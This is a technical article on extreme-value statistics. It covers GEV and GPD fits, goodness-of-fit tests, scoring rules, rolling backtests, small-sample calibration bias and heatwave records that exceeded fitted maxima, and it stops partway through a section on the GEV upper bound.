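# Extreme-value models: why a good fit to past data can mislead, and what rolling out-of-sample tests show

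## Extreme-value models, goodness of fit and forecasts

Extreme-value models are probability distributions for the largest values in a series, such as the hottest day of the year, the highest flood at a river gauge or the worst daily loss on a portfolio. Engineers, insurers, banks and climate scientists use them to estimate the chance of events near or above the largest on record. For example, a dike may have to hold back a flood that has a 1% chance of occurring in any given year, and on many rivers nobody has measured a flood that large. The analyst fits a curve to the recorded extremes and extrapolates it to larger values.

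The obvious check on such a curve is its in-sample fit, or how well it matches the data used to fit it. This check covers only the range of the data, and users usually want an answer outside that range. In December 1999, about 911 mm of rain fell in three days on the Venezuelan coastal state of Vargas, and landslides and debris flows killed an estimated 30,000 people. Belzile and Davison (2020), in *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes*, report that an earlier fit to the local airport's annual maxima up to 1998 implied a return period of roughly 18 million years for such an event. More elaborate models gave far more reasonable figures.

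An out-of-sample test is harder to pass because it uses data that were not used to estimate or choose the model. In a backtest, the analyst picks a past date, fits the model to the data available then, forecasts the next value, scores the forecast against what happened, and repeats the process at the next date.

### Block maxima and threshold exceedances

The two standard models rest on limit theorems, much as the normal distribution rests on the central limit theorem. Cut a long series into blocks of m observations (a year of daily values, say) and keep the largest value in each. Suppose the observations are independent draws from one distribution. Suppose also that the block maximum, once shifted and rescaled by suitable constants, settles down to some non-degenerate distribution as m grows. By the extremal types theorem, which Fisher and Tippett set out in 1928 and Gnedenko proved in full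 in 1943, that limit can only be a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution:

G(y) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(y − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) } if ξ ≠ 0

G(y) = exp{ −exp[−(y − μ)/σ] } if ξ = 0

Here μ is the location, σ > 0 the scale and ξ the shape, and the first formula applies wherever the square bracket is positive. The shape parameter sets the tail:

- If ξ is negative (the Weibull case), the distribution has a finite maximum at μ − σ/ξ, and values above it have probability zero.
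- If ξ is zero (the Gumbel case), the tail falls off exponentially and has no upper limit.
- If ξ is positive (the Fréchet case), the tail falls off as a power law, in proportion to y^(−1/ξ). The power κ = 1/ξ is the tail exponent, and the variance is infinite when κ is below 2.

The Fréchet distribution has a lower bound, also at μ − σ/ξ. Krakauer (2024), in *Extending the Blended Generalized Extreme Value Distribution*, points out that only the Gumbel distribution gives positive density to every real number.

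Keeping one value per block throws away a good deal. If a year brings three great storms, the annual maximum records one. The alternative is to keep every observation above a high threshold u and model the excess x over it. A second theorem, from work by Balkema, de Haan and Pickands in the 1970s, shows that the only possible non-degenerate limit for rescaled excesses, as the threshold rises, is the generalized Pareto distribution (GPD):

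H(x) = 1 − (1 + ξx/σᵤ)^(−1/ξ) if ξ ≠ 0

H(x) = 1 − exp(−x/σᵤ) if ξ = 0

The shape ξ is the same as for the maxima. The scale σᵤ depends on the threshold, and if the GPD holds above u, it also holds above any higher v, with scale σᵤ + ξ(v − u). Similarly, if annual maxima follow a GEV, the maximum of T independent years follows another GEV with the same shape, location μ + σ(T^ξ − 1)/ξ and scale σT^ξ. These stability properties are the only justification for extrapolation, because they let a curve fitted to annual maxima determine the curve for 100-year maxima.

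The theorems concern infinitely long blocks and infinitely high thresholds, but analysts have to use finite ones. Short blocks or a low threshold give many data points, but the limit formula may not apply to them, which can bias the estimates. Long blocks or a high threshold make the formula more accurate but leave few points, so the estimates vary widely. *How long should a block be?* (Belzile and Davison, 2026) illustrates this trade-off with 921 daily maximum wind gusts from Cheeseboro in Southern California, recorded in January and on the first day of February between 1996 and 2026. The strongest gust was 92 miles per hour. With one-day blocks, the fitted GEV put the 50-year maximum very far above that. Longer blocks gave roughly similar curves, with more moderate extremes.

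A fitted model usually reaches its users as a return level, the value that an annual maximum exceeds with probability 1/T. Solving G(z) = 1 − 1/T gives

z = μ + (σ/ξ) { [−log(1 − 1/T)]^(−ξ) − 1 }

or z = μ − σ log[−log(1 − 1/T)] in the Gumbel case. Take annual maximum daily rainfall with μ = 50 mm, σ = 15 mm and ξ = 0.1. For T = 100, −log(0.99) is 0.01005, and raising that to the power −0.1 gives 1.584. The 100-year level is then 50 + 150 × 0.584 = 137.6 mm. The same sum with other shapes and periods gives the following levels, in millimetres.

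| Shape ξ | 10-year level | 100-year level | 1,000-year level |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 (maximum possible: 200) | 80.2 | 105.3 | 124.8 |
| 0 | 83.8 | 119.0 | 153.6 |
| 0.1 | 87.9 | 137.6 | 199.3 |

The three curves lie within 8 mm of each other at the 10-year level but are 75 mm apart at the 1,000-year level. Fifty years of data contain about five values above the 10-year level, and those values provide most of the information about which row of the table is right.

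The name "100-year level" also misleads people about timing. The chance of at least one exceedance in 100 independent years is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

### How analysts judge the fit

Most analysts estimate the parameters by maximum likelihood. The log-likelihood ℓ(θ) is the sum of log f(yᵢ; θ) over the observations, where f is the model's density and θ stands for all its parameters. The estimate is the θ that maximizes this sum, and the maximized value also measures fit. A model's maximized value is always at least as high as that of any special case of it, so analysts usually compare models by Akaike's information criterion, AIC = 2k − 2ℓ, where k is the number of estimated parameters, ℓ is the maximized log-likelihood, and lower values are better. AIC only ranks the candidates, so the top-ranked model can still be a bad one.

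People use plots to judge absolute fit. They sort the n observations and assign the k-th smallest a plotting position, such as k/(n + 1), as its empirical probability. A probability plot compares these positions with the model's probabilities for the same observations, and a quantile plot compares the observations with the model's quantiles at these positions. If the model is right, the points lie near the diagonal. With 50 annual maxima, the highest point is at probability 50/51, roughly the 51-year level, and the plots have no points beyond it.

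Formal tests reduce the same comparison to one number. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest vertical gap between the empirical distribution function and the fitted one. The Anderson–Darling statistic adds up the squared gaps over the whole range, weighting each by 1/[u(1 − u)], where u is the fitted cumulative probability, so gaps in the tails count for more. In *Automated Threshold Selection for Extreme Value Analysis via Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, Bader, Yan and Zhang (2016) compared four tests on simulated threshold data and found Anderson–Darling the most powerful in the vast majority of cases.

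The textbook critical values for both tests are valid only if the parameters were known beforehand. In practice, analysts estimate the parameters from the data they are testing, which pulls the fitted curve towards those data. Capasso, Alessi and colleagues (2008), in *On approximating the distributions of goodness-of-fit test statistics*, measured the difference this makes for a normal distribution with 100 observations and a 5% test. The correct critical value for Anderson–Darling was 0.74, compared with 2.47 for known parameters. For Kolmogorov–Smirnov, in its usual scaled form, the values were 0.90 and 1.36. An analyst who gets an Anderson–Darling value of 1.5 and compares it with 2.47 will pass a model that the test should have rejected, and a larger sample does not close the gap. Analysts can find the correct critical value by simulating many samples from the fitted model, re-estimating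 the parameters on each, and recomputing the statistic.

For the GPD, the correct critical values also depend on the shape parameter. Bader and colleagues built tables of them by simulating two million samples at each of a grid of shapes. They also point out a problem with testing thresholds from the lowest upwards and stopping at the first one that passes. Unless the test has high power, a threshold that is too low can pass by chance, and the sample then includes data that do not belong to the tail.

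Goodness of fit is harder to check when the distribution changes with covariates, as when the location of a temperature GEV rises with global warming or a mooring line's peak tension depends on wind and waves. Every observation then has its own distribution. The standard method is to convert each observation to its probability under its fitted distribution and check that these probabilities look uniform between 0 and 1. Mackay, Richards and Jonathan (2026), in *Diagnostic Tools for Extreme Value Regression Models*, show how much a single pooled check can miss, and offer new tools that work region by region across the covariates.

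Their "standardised tail plot" ranks the n observations in a region from most to least extreme by fitted exceedance probability, and takes minus the natural logarithm of each probability. If the model is right, the k-th value has expectation 1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/n. The plot shows this expectation minus the actual value, against the rank k. For the most extreme ranks, the sampling spread of this difference hardly depends on n, so hundreds of regions of different sizes fit on one chart with one set of confidence bands. With n = 100, the expected value for the top observation is about 5.19. If the fitted model gives that observation an exceedance probability of 0.0001, its actual value is 9.21, and a correct model would produce something that extreme only about 1% of the time. A companion plot converts the deviation at every rank to a standard normal scale, and a summary statistic, EMAD, adds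 up the absolute differences in the tail plot. EMAD is more sensitive to errors in the upper tail than the right-tail version of Anderson–Darling.

Mackay and colleagues trained 2,500 neural-network tail models on simulated five-dimensional data and tested them on 50,000 new observations in 360 regions. Global and regional fit were nearly unrelated. The model with the best global EMAD result failed the regional check (p = 0.0005). In a second example, on a floating wind turbine, three networks with good global scores fitted badly near the edge of the covariate range, where a much simpler model with one fewer covariate did better. Mackay and colleagues use hold-out data throughout because fitting absorbs some of the random variation, so confidence bands meant for new data are too wide for the training data.

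### Predictive distributions and their scores

A return level is a single number taken from a fitted curve, and next year's outcome would be uncertain even if that number were known exactly. The natural thing to test is therefore a predictive distribution, a forecast that gives a probability to every possible outcome. The simplest is the plug-in forecast, which inserts the estimated parameters into the GEV or GPD formula as though they were the true ones. Because it ignores estimation error, it tends to make extremes look too rare.

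Such forecasts are calibrated if events with a forecast probability of, say, 10% happen about 10% of the time. Friederichs and Thorarinsdottir (2012), in *Forecast verification for extreme value distributions*, describe the usual check, a histogram of each forecast's cumulative probability at the observed outcome. A flat histogram is consistent with calibration, and a U-shaped one means that the forecasts were too narrow. Ranking forecasters requires a score as well, because a vague forecast can be perfectly calibrated.

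A score S(F, y) turns a forecast F and an outcome y into a penalty. It is a proper scoring rule if its expected value is lowest when the forecaster states the true distribution, so that nobody gains by shading a forecast. Some authors reverse the sign and call higher scores better; here lower is always better. The log score is minus the logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome:

log score = −log f(y)

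The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the forecast's cumulative distribution with a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome:

CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1{y ≤ x}]² dx

The quantile loss applies to a forecast q of a single quantile at level τ, such as the 90% quantile or a bank's Value-at-Risk:

quantile loss = τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q

In a small example, the forecast for a rainfall excess over a threshold is a GPD with ξ = 0 and scale σᵤ = 10 mm, and the outcome is x = 20 mm. The density there is e^(−2)/10 = 0.0135, so the log score is 4.30. The CRPS for this distribution is x − σᵤ[2H(x) − ½], which with H(20) = 0.865 gives 20 − 10 × 1.229 = 7.71 mm. The 90% quantile is 10 × log 10 = 23.0 mm, which is 3.0 mm above the outcome, so the quantile loss is 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.30 mm. The next table compares this forecast with one of scale 20 mm, for outcomes of 20 and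 40 mm.

| Forecast scale | Outcome | Log score | CRPS | Quantile loss (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 20 mm | 4.30 | 7.71 | 0.30 |
| 20 mm | 20 mm | 4.00 | 4.72 | 2.61 |
| 10 mm | 40 mm | 6.30 | 25.37 | 15.28 |
| 20 mm | 40 mm | 5.00 | 15.41 | 0.61 |

For the 20 mm outcome, the wider forecast does better on the log score and the CRPS, and the narrower one does better on the quantile loss. One outcome proves little, but Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) note in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with infinite data. Proper scores guarantee only that the true distribution scores best in the long run. In applied work the true distribution is not among the candidates, so choosing a score partly means deciding which errors matter.

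Each score also has a weakness with extremes. The log score depends only on the density at the outcome and is infinite if that density was zero, which can happen whenever a fitted GEV has a finite maximum. The CRPS stays finite in that case, but it does not exist for a GEV with shape 1 or more, where the mean is infinite (*Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, 2023). The CRPS also equals twice the quantile loss averaged over all levels τ, so the far tail makes up only a small part of it.

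To compare two models, one scores both on the same outcomes and averages the loss differential, the difference between their scores.

### Rolling and expanding windows

Splitting a series once into a fitting period and a test period gives only one forecast origin, so the assessment of the model may depend on what happened just after that origin. Moving the origin forward gives many forecasts under varied conditions.

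1. Choose an initial window of w observations, a forecast horizon of H observations and a step s. Set the origin t equal to w.
2. Fit each model. With a rolling window, use the most recent w observations, from t − w + 1 to t. With an expanding window, use everything from 1 to t.
3. Issue a predictive distribution for each of the next H observations.
4. Score these forecasts against the outcomes.
5. Move the origin forward by s and return to step 2. Stop when fewer than H observations remain after the origin.
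6. Average the scores of each model and the loss differentials between models.

Krakauer ran the expanding version on annual maximum temperatures for 1940–2023, a series of 84 values at each location, with w = 30 and both H and s equal to 1. The first forecast was for year 31, based on the previous 30 years, and the last was for year 84, based on the previous 83. This gave 54 forecasts per location.

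Backtests most often go wrong at step 2. Every choice that depends on data, including the threshold, the block length and whether to allow a trend, should be made using only the data in the window. If the threshold is chosen from the full series, future data influences every forecast.

Econometricians often call expanding windows "recursive", and forecasters call rolling windows "sliding". Expanding windows suit short series because they use all the history, and *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasting, reports that most practitioners prefer them. Rolling windows drop old data that may no longer apply. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) describes a compromise for short series, in which the window expands at first and then rolls. Both kinds of window test a method on only one historical sequence of events, and *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning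 and Econometrics* (2026) warns that a method can suit that sequence by accident.

### Why in-sample fit is optimistic

All this labour would be unnecessary if a model's in-sample log-likelihood were a fair guide to its log score on new data. It is too favourable, and in large, well-behaved samples one can work out by how much. Hansen (2010), in *A Winner's Curse for Econometric Models*, begins with the simplest possible case. Take n observations from a normal distribution with variance 1 and unknown mean, and estimate the mean by the sample average. Write Z₁ for the error of that average multiplied by √n, which makes Z₁ a standard normal variable. On the data that produced it, the estimate beats the true mean, and twice the gain in log-likelihood is

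Z₁²

Now evaluate the same estimate on n new observations, whose own average has scaled error Z₂. Twice the gain over the true mean is

−Z₁² + 2Z₁Z₂

The first quantity averages +1 and the second −1. Because the term Z₁² appears in both with opposite signs, the two are linked in every sample, not only on average. In any particular sample, the improvement in fit that comes from fitting noise equals the expected loss of fit on new data.

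Hansen extends this to models with k parameters. In the limit, twice the in-sample gain in log-likelihood over the true parameters follows a chi-squared distribution with mean k, and twice the gain on new data of equal size has mean −k. So on average, the fitted parameters give a log-likelihood k/2 higher than the true parameters do in sample, and k/2 lower on the new data. The correlation between the two gains is about −0.58 for any k.

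Analysts of extremes often choose between a two-parameter Gumbel distribution and a three-parameter GEV. If annual maxima follow a Gumbel distribution, the fitted Gumbel's log-likelihood on the data used for fitting is on average 1 unit higher than the true distribution's, and the fitted GEV's is 1.5 units higher. On an equally long stretch of new data, they are on average 1 and 1.5 units lower. The GEV is therefore half a unit ahead of the Gumbel on the old data and half a unit behind on the new, only because it also estimates a shape parameter whose true value is zero.

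AIC corrects for the average gap between in-sample log-likelihood and expected log-likelihood on new data. This gap is k/2 + k/2 = k, so AIC subtracts k from ℓ and, by convention, multiplies the result by −2. In the example, the GEV's extra penalty of 1 turns its lead of 0.5 into a deficit of 0.5, which matches its expected deficit on new data.

The expected loss varies between samples, however. AIC selects the GEV whenever twice its log-likelihood lead exceeds 2, which has a probability of about 16% for a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom. In those samples the noise looks most like a non-zero shape. By Hansen's result, the expected loss on new data equals the in-sample lead, which averages about 1.8 units across those samples, more than three times the overall average of 0.5. An analyst who relies on AIC will therefore usually pick the Gumbel, but will pick the GEV in the samples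 where its expected loss is largest.

The problem grows with more candidates. In one of Hansen's calculations, 20 regression models each use a single predictor that has no relation to the outcome. For the model with the best AIC, the criterion implied a fit of −97.15 on new data (minus the sum of squared errors, so higher is better), but the actual fit was −104.94. The model with the worst AIC did better, at −100.00. Something similar can happen with real data. Hansen took a benchmark forecast of US unemployment and added whichever of 260 candidate predictors most improved the fit up to 1994. This reduced the mean squared error in-sample from 1.02 to 0.55 but raised it after 1994 from 0.26 to 0.56.

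A larger model starts with a handicap on new data, so outperforming a smaller one in a backtest is stronger evidence for it than doing so by the same margin in-sample. The handicap is smaller with an expanding window, because the estimates improve as the test proceeds. When the test period is as long as the initial window, the expected handicap in log-likelihood drops from k/2 to about 0.35k. Either amount is small compared with the noise. With 50 new annual maxima, half a unit of log-likelihood is 0.01 per forecast, which is too small a difference to detect from 50 forecasts.

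The k/2 rule assumes that the model family contains the true distribution. For a misspecified family the correction differs, and Takeuchi derived it in 1976. The rule also assumes that the new data come from the same distribution as the old, which may not hold in a warming climate or a changing market. Estimation must also be regular, which for the GEV and GPD requires ξ above −1/2. Belzile and Davison (2020) think this condition is seldom a concern in practice, since estimates below −0.3 are rare. But they find that with only 20 to 50 exceedances, estimates of the GPD's shape tend to be too low, so extrapolation far into the tail tends to understate extreme events even when the model is correct.

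The rule also fails in small samples for a more basic reason. A true Gumbel distribution has no bounds, but a fitted GEV almost never has a shape of exactly zero, so it has a hard upper or lower bound. A future value can therefore always fall where the fitted density is zero, which makes the log score infinite. However small the probability of this, it makes the expected log score of the plug-in GEV infinite at every finite sample size. Hansen's half unit is the mean of the limiting distribution, which describes an ordinary run of years but does not account for the rare observation beyond the bound.

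## Simulated annual maxima: forecasts that fail even when the model is right

When a forecast from real data fails, the model may be wrong, the climate or market may have changed, or the record may be too short to estimate the parameters accurately. A simulation can isolate the effect of the short record. The analyst chooses the true distribution, draws data from it and fits the same family of distributions, so any failure comes from estimation error.

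Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025), in *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors*, ran this experiment on plug-in forecasts from twelve distributions. Their procedure has four steps.

1. Choose the true parameters and draw many training samples of n values each. For the GEV they used location 0, scale 1 and shape −0.25, and drew 5,000 samples of 50 values, like 5,000 alternative versions of a 50-year record.
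2. Choose the exceedance probabilities α to test, such as 1/200.
3. Fit the model to each sample by maximum likelihood and compute the return level q for each α. Then put q into the true distribution function F. The result, 1 − F(q), is the real chance that a new annual maximum exceeds the level.
4. Average these real chances over all the samples.

They call the average the predictive coverage probability. If the distribution never changed, the exceedance rate in a very long backtest would approach this value. It equals α for a calibrated method, but with 50 values per sample it was well above α for both the GEV and the normal distribution.

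| Stated return period | GEV: exceedances relative to stated | GEV: real return period | Normal: exceedances relative to stated | Normal: real return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1.38 times | 36 years | 1.24 times | 40 years |
| 100 years | 1.69 times | 59 years | 1.35 times | 74 years |
| 150 years | 1.97 times | 76 years | 1.42 times | 106 years |
| 200 years | 2.24 times | 89 years | 1.48 times | 135 years |

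So new values exceed the fitted 200-year level more than twice as often as stated, even though the model is exactly right. Probability-weighted moments, a common alternative to maximum likelihood, did only very slightly better. If a government built 1,000 flood defences, each to a 100-year level fitted to its own independent 50-year record, it would expect 10 failures a year but get about 17 at the rate in the table.

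*Maximum Likelihood and Calibrating Prior Prediction Reliability Bias Reference Charts* (2025) extends the experiment to 18 distributions and to samples of 5 to 200 values. It also keeps the fits with extreme shape estimates, which Jewson and colleagues had to drop, and this changes the results slightly. For a GEV fitted to 50 values, an event with a stated probability of 1 in 500 has a real probability between 1 in 87 and 1 in 220, depending on the true shape. With 10 values and a true shape of 0.3, the real probability is between 1 in 15 and 1 in 20. Even with 130 values, stated and real probabilities begin to diverge at around the 50-year level. Adding a trend widens the gap, because more parameters have to be estimated from the same data.

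### Why the errors do not cancel

The estimated return level is too high in some samples and too low in others. These errors can cancel in the return level, but they do not cancel in the exceedance probability.

The exponential distribution shows this with very little algebra. Draw 10 values from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and let m be their average, which is also the maximum-likelihood estimate of the mean. The fitted level with a stated exceedance probability of 1% is m × log 100, or 4.61m. Because m averages exactly 1, this level is correct on average. The real chance that a new value exceeds it is

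e^(−4.61m)

This curve is convex in m, so the real chance rises more when m is too low than it falls when m is too high by the same amount. The standard deviation of m is 0.32. The real chance is 4.3% if m is one standard deviation too low and 0.23% if it is one standard deviation too high. The average of the two is 2.3%, which matches the exact average over all possible samples, (1 + 4.61/10)^(−10). Half of all samples give a real chance below about 1.2%, so a minority of samples with a low m causes most of the excess.

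For a stated return period T and a sample of size n, a second-order expansion of the curve gives an average exceedance probability of roughly

(1/T) × [1 + (log T)²/(2n)]

The second term in the bracket comes from multiplying the curvature of the tail probability by the variance of the estimate. It grows with the return period and shrinks in inverse proportion to the sample size.

The GEV's tail is curved in the same way. With the parameters Jewson and colleagues used, the true 200-year level is 2.94. New values exceed a level set 0.4 too low in 1.8% of years, and one set 0.4 too high in 0.08%. The average is 0.93%, nearly double the stated 0.5%. Errors in the estimated shape add to this excess.

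An unbiased return level can therefore be badly calibrated. Jewson and colleagues argue that users need calibration because they can check it against actual outcomes, while they can compare estimates with the true parameters only in a simulation. The corrected return levels in their work are too high on average, and for the distributions they can calibrate exactly, calibration requires this bias.

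### Why tests of fit do not detect the problem

The probability that 50 years of annual maxima contain no value above the true 100-year level is 0.99^50, or about 0.61. If the analyst's "100-year" level actually has a 2% chance of being exceeded each year, the probability of no exceedance in 50 years is still 0.98^50, or about 0.36. A 50-year sample with no exceedances is therefore only weak evidence about whether the estimated level is right or too low.

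Formal tests are also poor at detecting this difference. At that level the fitted distribution function is 0.99 and the true one is 0.98, a vertical gap of 0.01. With 50 observations and known parameters, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5% level rejects only if the largest gap between the empirical and fitted functions exceeds about 0.19. With estimated parameters, the threshold is about 0.13 for a normal distribution. The critical value for known parameters would fall to 0.01 only with around 18,500 years of data. The Anderson–Darling statistic gives extra weight to the tails, but this cannot help where the sample has no observations.

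Counting exceedances needs far less data, but it still needs about 900 independent years for an 80% chance of distinguishing a 2% exceedance rate from a 1% rate. No single station has a record that long, so backtests of extremes usually have to pool many locations.

When an estimated return level is too low, it is usually because the sample happens to lack large values, and the curve tends to fit such a sample well.

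### Fitted maxima that are too low

Krakauer measured the error in the maximum of a fitted GEV with negative shape. He drew 100 samples of 100 values each from a GEV with location 0, scale 1 and shape −0.2, whose true maximum is 5. The median fitted maximum was 4.70. That shortfall is nearly harmless, because this distribution produces a value above 4.70 less than once in a million years.

The lowest fitted maximum, however, was 2.83, the 98.5th percentile of the true distribution. That model rules out values above 2.83, but they occur in 1.5% of years and have a 53% chance of occurring at least once in the next 50 years. A fitted maximum cannot lie below the largest value in the training data, so this sample of 100 had nothing above 2.83. About 22% of samples of this size don't.

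The chance that a new value exceeds the fitted maximum depends mainly on the length of the record. For a GEV with a trend in its location parameter, the *Reference Charts* put this chance at roughly 5% with 10 observations and 0.1% with 200. It is higher when the true shape parameter is more negative. Real temperatures also exceeded the fitted maximum in some of Krakauer's forecasts.

In a second simulation, Krakauer added independent normal noise, with standard deviation 1, to every value. The true distribution then has no maximum, and the GEV is only an approximation to it. The fitted shape was still negative, and the median fitted maximum was 5.00. By direct calculation, new values exceed 5.00 about once in 1,000 years, roughly a thousand times as often as values exceed the median fitted maximum in the first simulation.

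Krakauer's remedy is a blended GEV, which follows the fitted GEV up to a chosen quantile (the 90th percentile in these simulations) and then transitions to a Gumbel tail with no upper limit. This guarantees a finite log score. But the blend is still a plug-in forecast, and it cannot reproduce the upper limit when the true distribution has one, as in the first simulation.

### Record length in a 13,000-year climate simulation

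The samples in these experiments mostly came from an exact GEV, which annual maxima follow only approximately. Patel and Schneider, in *When Climate Datasets Are Too Short*, used annual maxima from a physical simulation of an "aquaplanet", a simplified planet covered by ocean. The simulation covered 250 years, of which they discarded the first two. Distant points at the same latitude, north or south, have the same climate because the planet is symmetric, so joining their records gave a stationary series of 12,896 years. They cut this series into short pieces, fitted a GEV to each, and compared the results with a GEV fitted to the whole series.

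First, estimates from shorter pieces scattered more. For daily precipitation at about 40° latitude, the middle half of the estimated 1,000-year levels spanned 28.6 mm with 10-year pieces, 12.8 mm with 30-year pieces and 6.8 mm with 100-year pieces.

The median estimate from the 10-year pieces was also too low at nearly all return periods beyond 10 years. Using more pieces makes the median more precise but does not remove this bias. This matters for climate modellers, who often run many short simulations instead of a few long ones. The bias comes from fitting each piece separately. If the climate is stationary, a single fit to the pooled maxima avoids it, which is how Patel and Schneider built their reference.

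Errors in the shape parameter caused most of the errors in return levels. Where the true shape was negative, as for temperature, estimates from short pieces were too negative, which made the return levels too low. In the few places where it was positive, the estimates tended to be slightly too high. Patel and Schneider connect this pattern with the rate at which block maxima approach the GEV as blocks get longer. That explanation is doubtful, since the blocks were always one year long and only the number of years changed. Small-sample bias in the estimates seems more likely.

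In a 500-year run of the full climate model GFDL-ESM4, estimates from short pieces of the run were too low for the 100-year temperature by up to 1.5 °C in places. Patel and Schneider conclude that records of 30 to 50 years are generally long enough to remove the bias. That conclusion applies to the median of many records, but an analyst normally has only one. An estimate from a single 30- or 50-year piece could still miss the return level by 20% in either direction. By the curvature argument, such scatter produces too many exceedances even when the median error is zero.

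### Using more of each year's data

Analysts can rarely wait for a longer record, but they can take more than one value from each year. Lennartz, Poschlod and Merz (2026), in *Benefits of the simplified MEV for analyzing hourly precipitation extremes*, tested one such method, the simplified metastatistical extreme value (sMEV) distribution. It splits the record into rainy periods separated by at least 12 dry hours and takes the highest hourly rainfall in each. In their data, a year had about 110 such periods. They fitted a Weibull distribution to the largest 5% of these values, so the fit relied on five or six values a year instead of one. This Weibull distribution has no upper limit, unlike the Weibull case of the GEV. The year's maximum stays below a given level only if the highest values in all 110 periods do, so its distribution function is the fitted one raised to the power 110.

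Lennartz and colleagues used 90 years of hourly rainfall from a climate model covering Germany and its surroundings. They resampled shorter records from these years, 100 times for each length, and measured how far the return levels differed from those based on all 90 years. With fewer than 25 years of data, the GEV's relative errors far exceeded 100%. With more than 30 years, the GEV's errors were about double the sMEV's for return periods above 25 years. The two methods gave similar return levels for return periods up to about 10 years.

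This comparison shows that the sMEV is more stable, but not that it is more accurate. The benchmark was a fit to the longer record, so a method that is wrong in the same way at every record length would score well. There is some reason to worry about this, because Lennartz and colleagues found that north of 53° N, more than 20% of the simulated annual maxima could fall outside the sMEV's 90% intervals, when 10% should. The sMEV also had its largest advantage in stability in the north. Its error for the 100-year level from 30 years of data was about a third of the GEV's in the north and half in the south.

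### Averaging over parameter uncertainty

Where the plug-in forecast uses a single set of parameters, a Bayesian forecast averages over all the sets that the data leave plausible:

p(y | data) = ∫ f(y; θ) L(θ) π(θ) dθ / ∫ L(θ) π(θ) dθ

Here f is the model's density for a new value y, L(θ) is the likelihood of the parameters θ, and π(θ) is the prior, a weight that the analyst assigns to each θ before seeing the data. Jewson and colleagues choose the prior to make the forecast probabilities match real frequencies, rather than to express beliefs, as priors usually do. They call it a calibrating prior.

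In the exponential example, a prior proportional to 1/mean makes the match exact. The forecast probability that a new value exceeds y becomes

(1 + y/(nm))^(−n)

which is a GPD with shape 1/n and scale m. Every distribution in the average has an exponential tail, yet the average itself has a power-law tail. With n = 10, the 1% level rises from 4.61m to 5.85m, and new values exceed it exactly 1% of the time.

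The same approach, with a prior proportional to 1/σ, works exactly for any distribution whose only parameters are location and scale, such as the normal and the Gumbel. It works because a change of units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, can turn any member of the family into any other. A change of units cannot alter the shape parameter, so the GEV and the GPD have no such prior, and the error of their plug-in forecasts depends on the unknown true shape.

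Jewson and colleagues resorted to trial and error to find a prior. The best candidate kept 1/σ for location and scale and gave every shape the same weight. With 100 values, its coverage was close to perfect. With 50 values in the main GEV experiment, exceedances were slightly rarer than forecast. Averaging over location and scale while fixing the shape at its estimate left a large error, and Jeffreys' prior, a standard choice, did worse than the plug-in forecast. Averaging over the parameters therefore doesn't guarantee calibration, because the choice of prior also matters.

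With 25 values, even the best candidate was unreliable, and a simpler model could do better than the correct one. When the data came from a GEV with shape −0.25, a normal distribution with its exact prior gave better-calibrated forecasts than the GEV. When the shape was −0.01, a Gumbel did. Jewson and colleagues call these results only suggestive.

In principle, the average also removes the hard upper limit, since some of the plausible shapes have none. Jewson and colleagues' fast approximation to the integral gives usable return levels for the GEV and GPD, but its densities break down at the fitted bounds. A log score therefore requires computing the integral by sampling, which Jewson's R package *fitdistcp* (2025) can do.

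In *Statistical Prediction of Peaks Over a Threshold*, Padoan and Rizzelli (2025) study the distribution of a future observation given that it exceeds a high threshold. They treat the GPD as an approximation, not as exactly right. Under conditions that include a shape above −1/2, they prove that prediction intervals from both plug-in and Bayesian forecasts reach their stated coverage as the sample grows, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either method. It is also of little help for small samples. In their worked example, the bound on the coverage error shrinks more slowly than the fourth root of the sample size grows, so halving the bound takes more than 16 times as much data.

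In Padoan and Rizzelli's analysis of summer temperatures in Milan, the two forecasts differed mainly for the most extreme days. Of 3,140 daily maxima from 1991 to 2023, they fitted the highest 169, all above about 34 °C. For a future day above 34 °C, the 95% prediction intervals were almost identical, at 34.1 to 37.5 °C for the plug-in forecast and 34.1 to 37.6 °C for the Bayesian one. For a day above a much higher threshold, about 37.6 °C by the plug-in estimate, the plug-in interval ended at 38.4 °C and the Bayesian one at 41.6 °C. The highest temperature in the data was 38.3 °C. They treated the days as independent, which hot days are not, so both forecasts probably understate the uncertainty.

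Standard model selection can't help choose between a plug-in and a Bayesian forecast, because both use the same model and likelihood and so have the same AIC. Jewson and colleagues show that the choice can make a large difference, using 122 years of annual maximum temperatures from De Bilt in the Netherlands and a trend tied to global warming. For the 2018 heatwave, the plug-in GEV gave a return period of 90 years in the climate of 2022. Three models with calibrating priors, one of them the same GEV, gave 34 to 52 years.

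## The hottest day of the year: records above the fitted maximum

In late June 2021 a heatwave hit the Pacific Northwest of the United States and Canada. The village of Lytton in British Columbia reached 49.6 °C, a Canadian record, and the province had an estimated 619 heat-related deaths. Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, averaged daily maximum temperatures over an area that includes Portland, Seattle and Vancouver. By this measure the hottest day of 2021 reached 39.7 °C, compared with a previous record of 34.0 °C.

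Philip and colleagues fitted a GEV to the annual maxima up to 2020, with a location parameter that rises in proportion to global mean temperature, and judged that it described those years very well. But its shape parameter was about −0.4, which put the highest possible temperature at about 35.5 ± 1.3 °C (two standard errors). A forecast from this model at the end of 2020 would have given the coming summer's heat a probability of zero.

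Clarkson, Eastoe and Leeson (2022), in *The importance of context in extreme value analysis*, fitted a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution to the pre-2021 annual maximum temperatures at each of 140 weather stations in Oregon, Washington and British Columbia. At 41% of the stations, the 2021 maximum exceeded the highest temperature possible under the fitted model, which adjusted for global warming. Without that adjustment, the figure was 48%.

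### Where the maximum comes from

With a negative shape, the bracket in the GEV formula falls to zero at a finite maximum:

y = μ − σ/ξ = μ + σ/|ξ|

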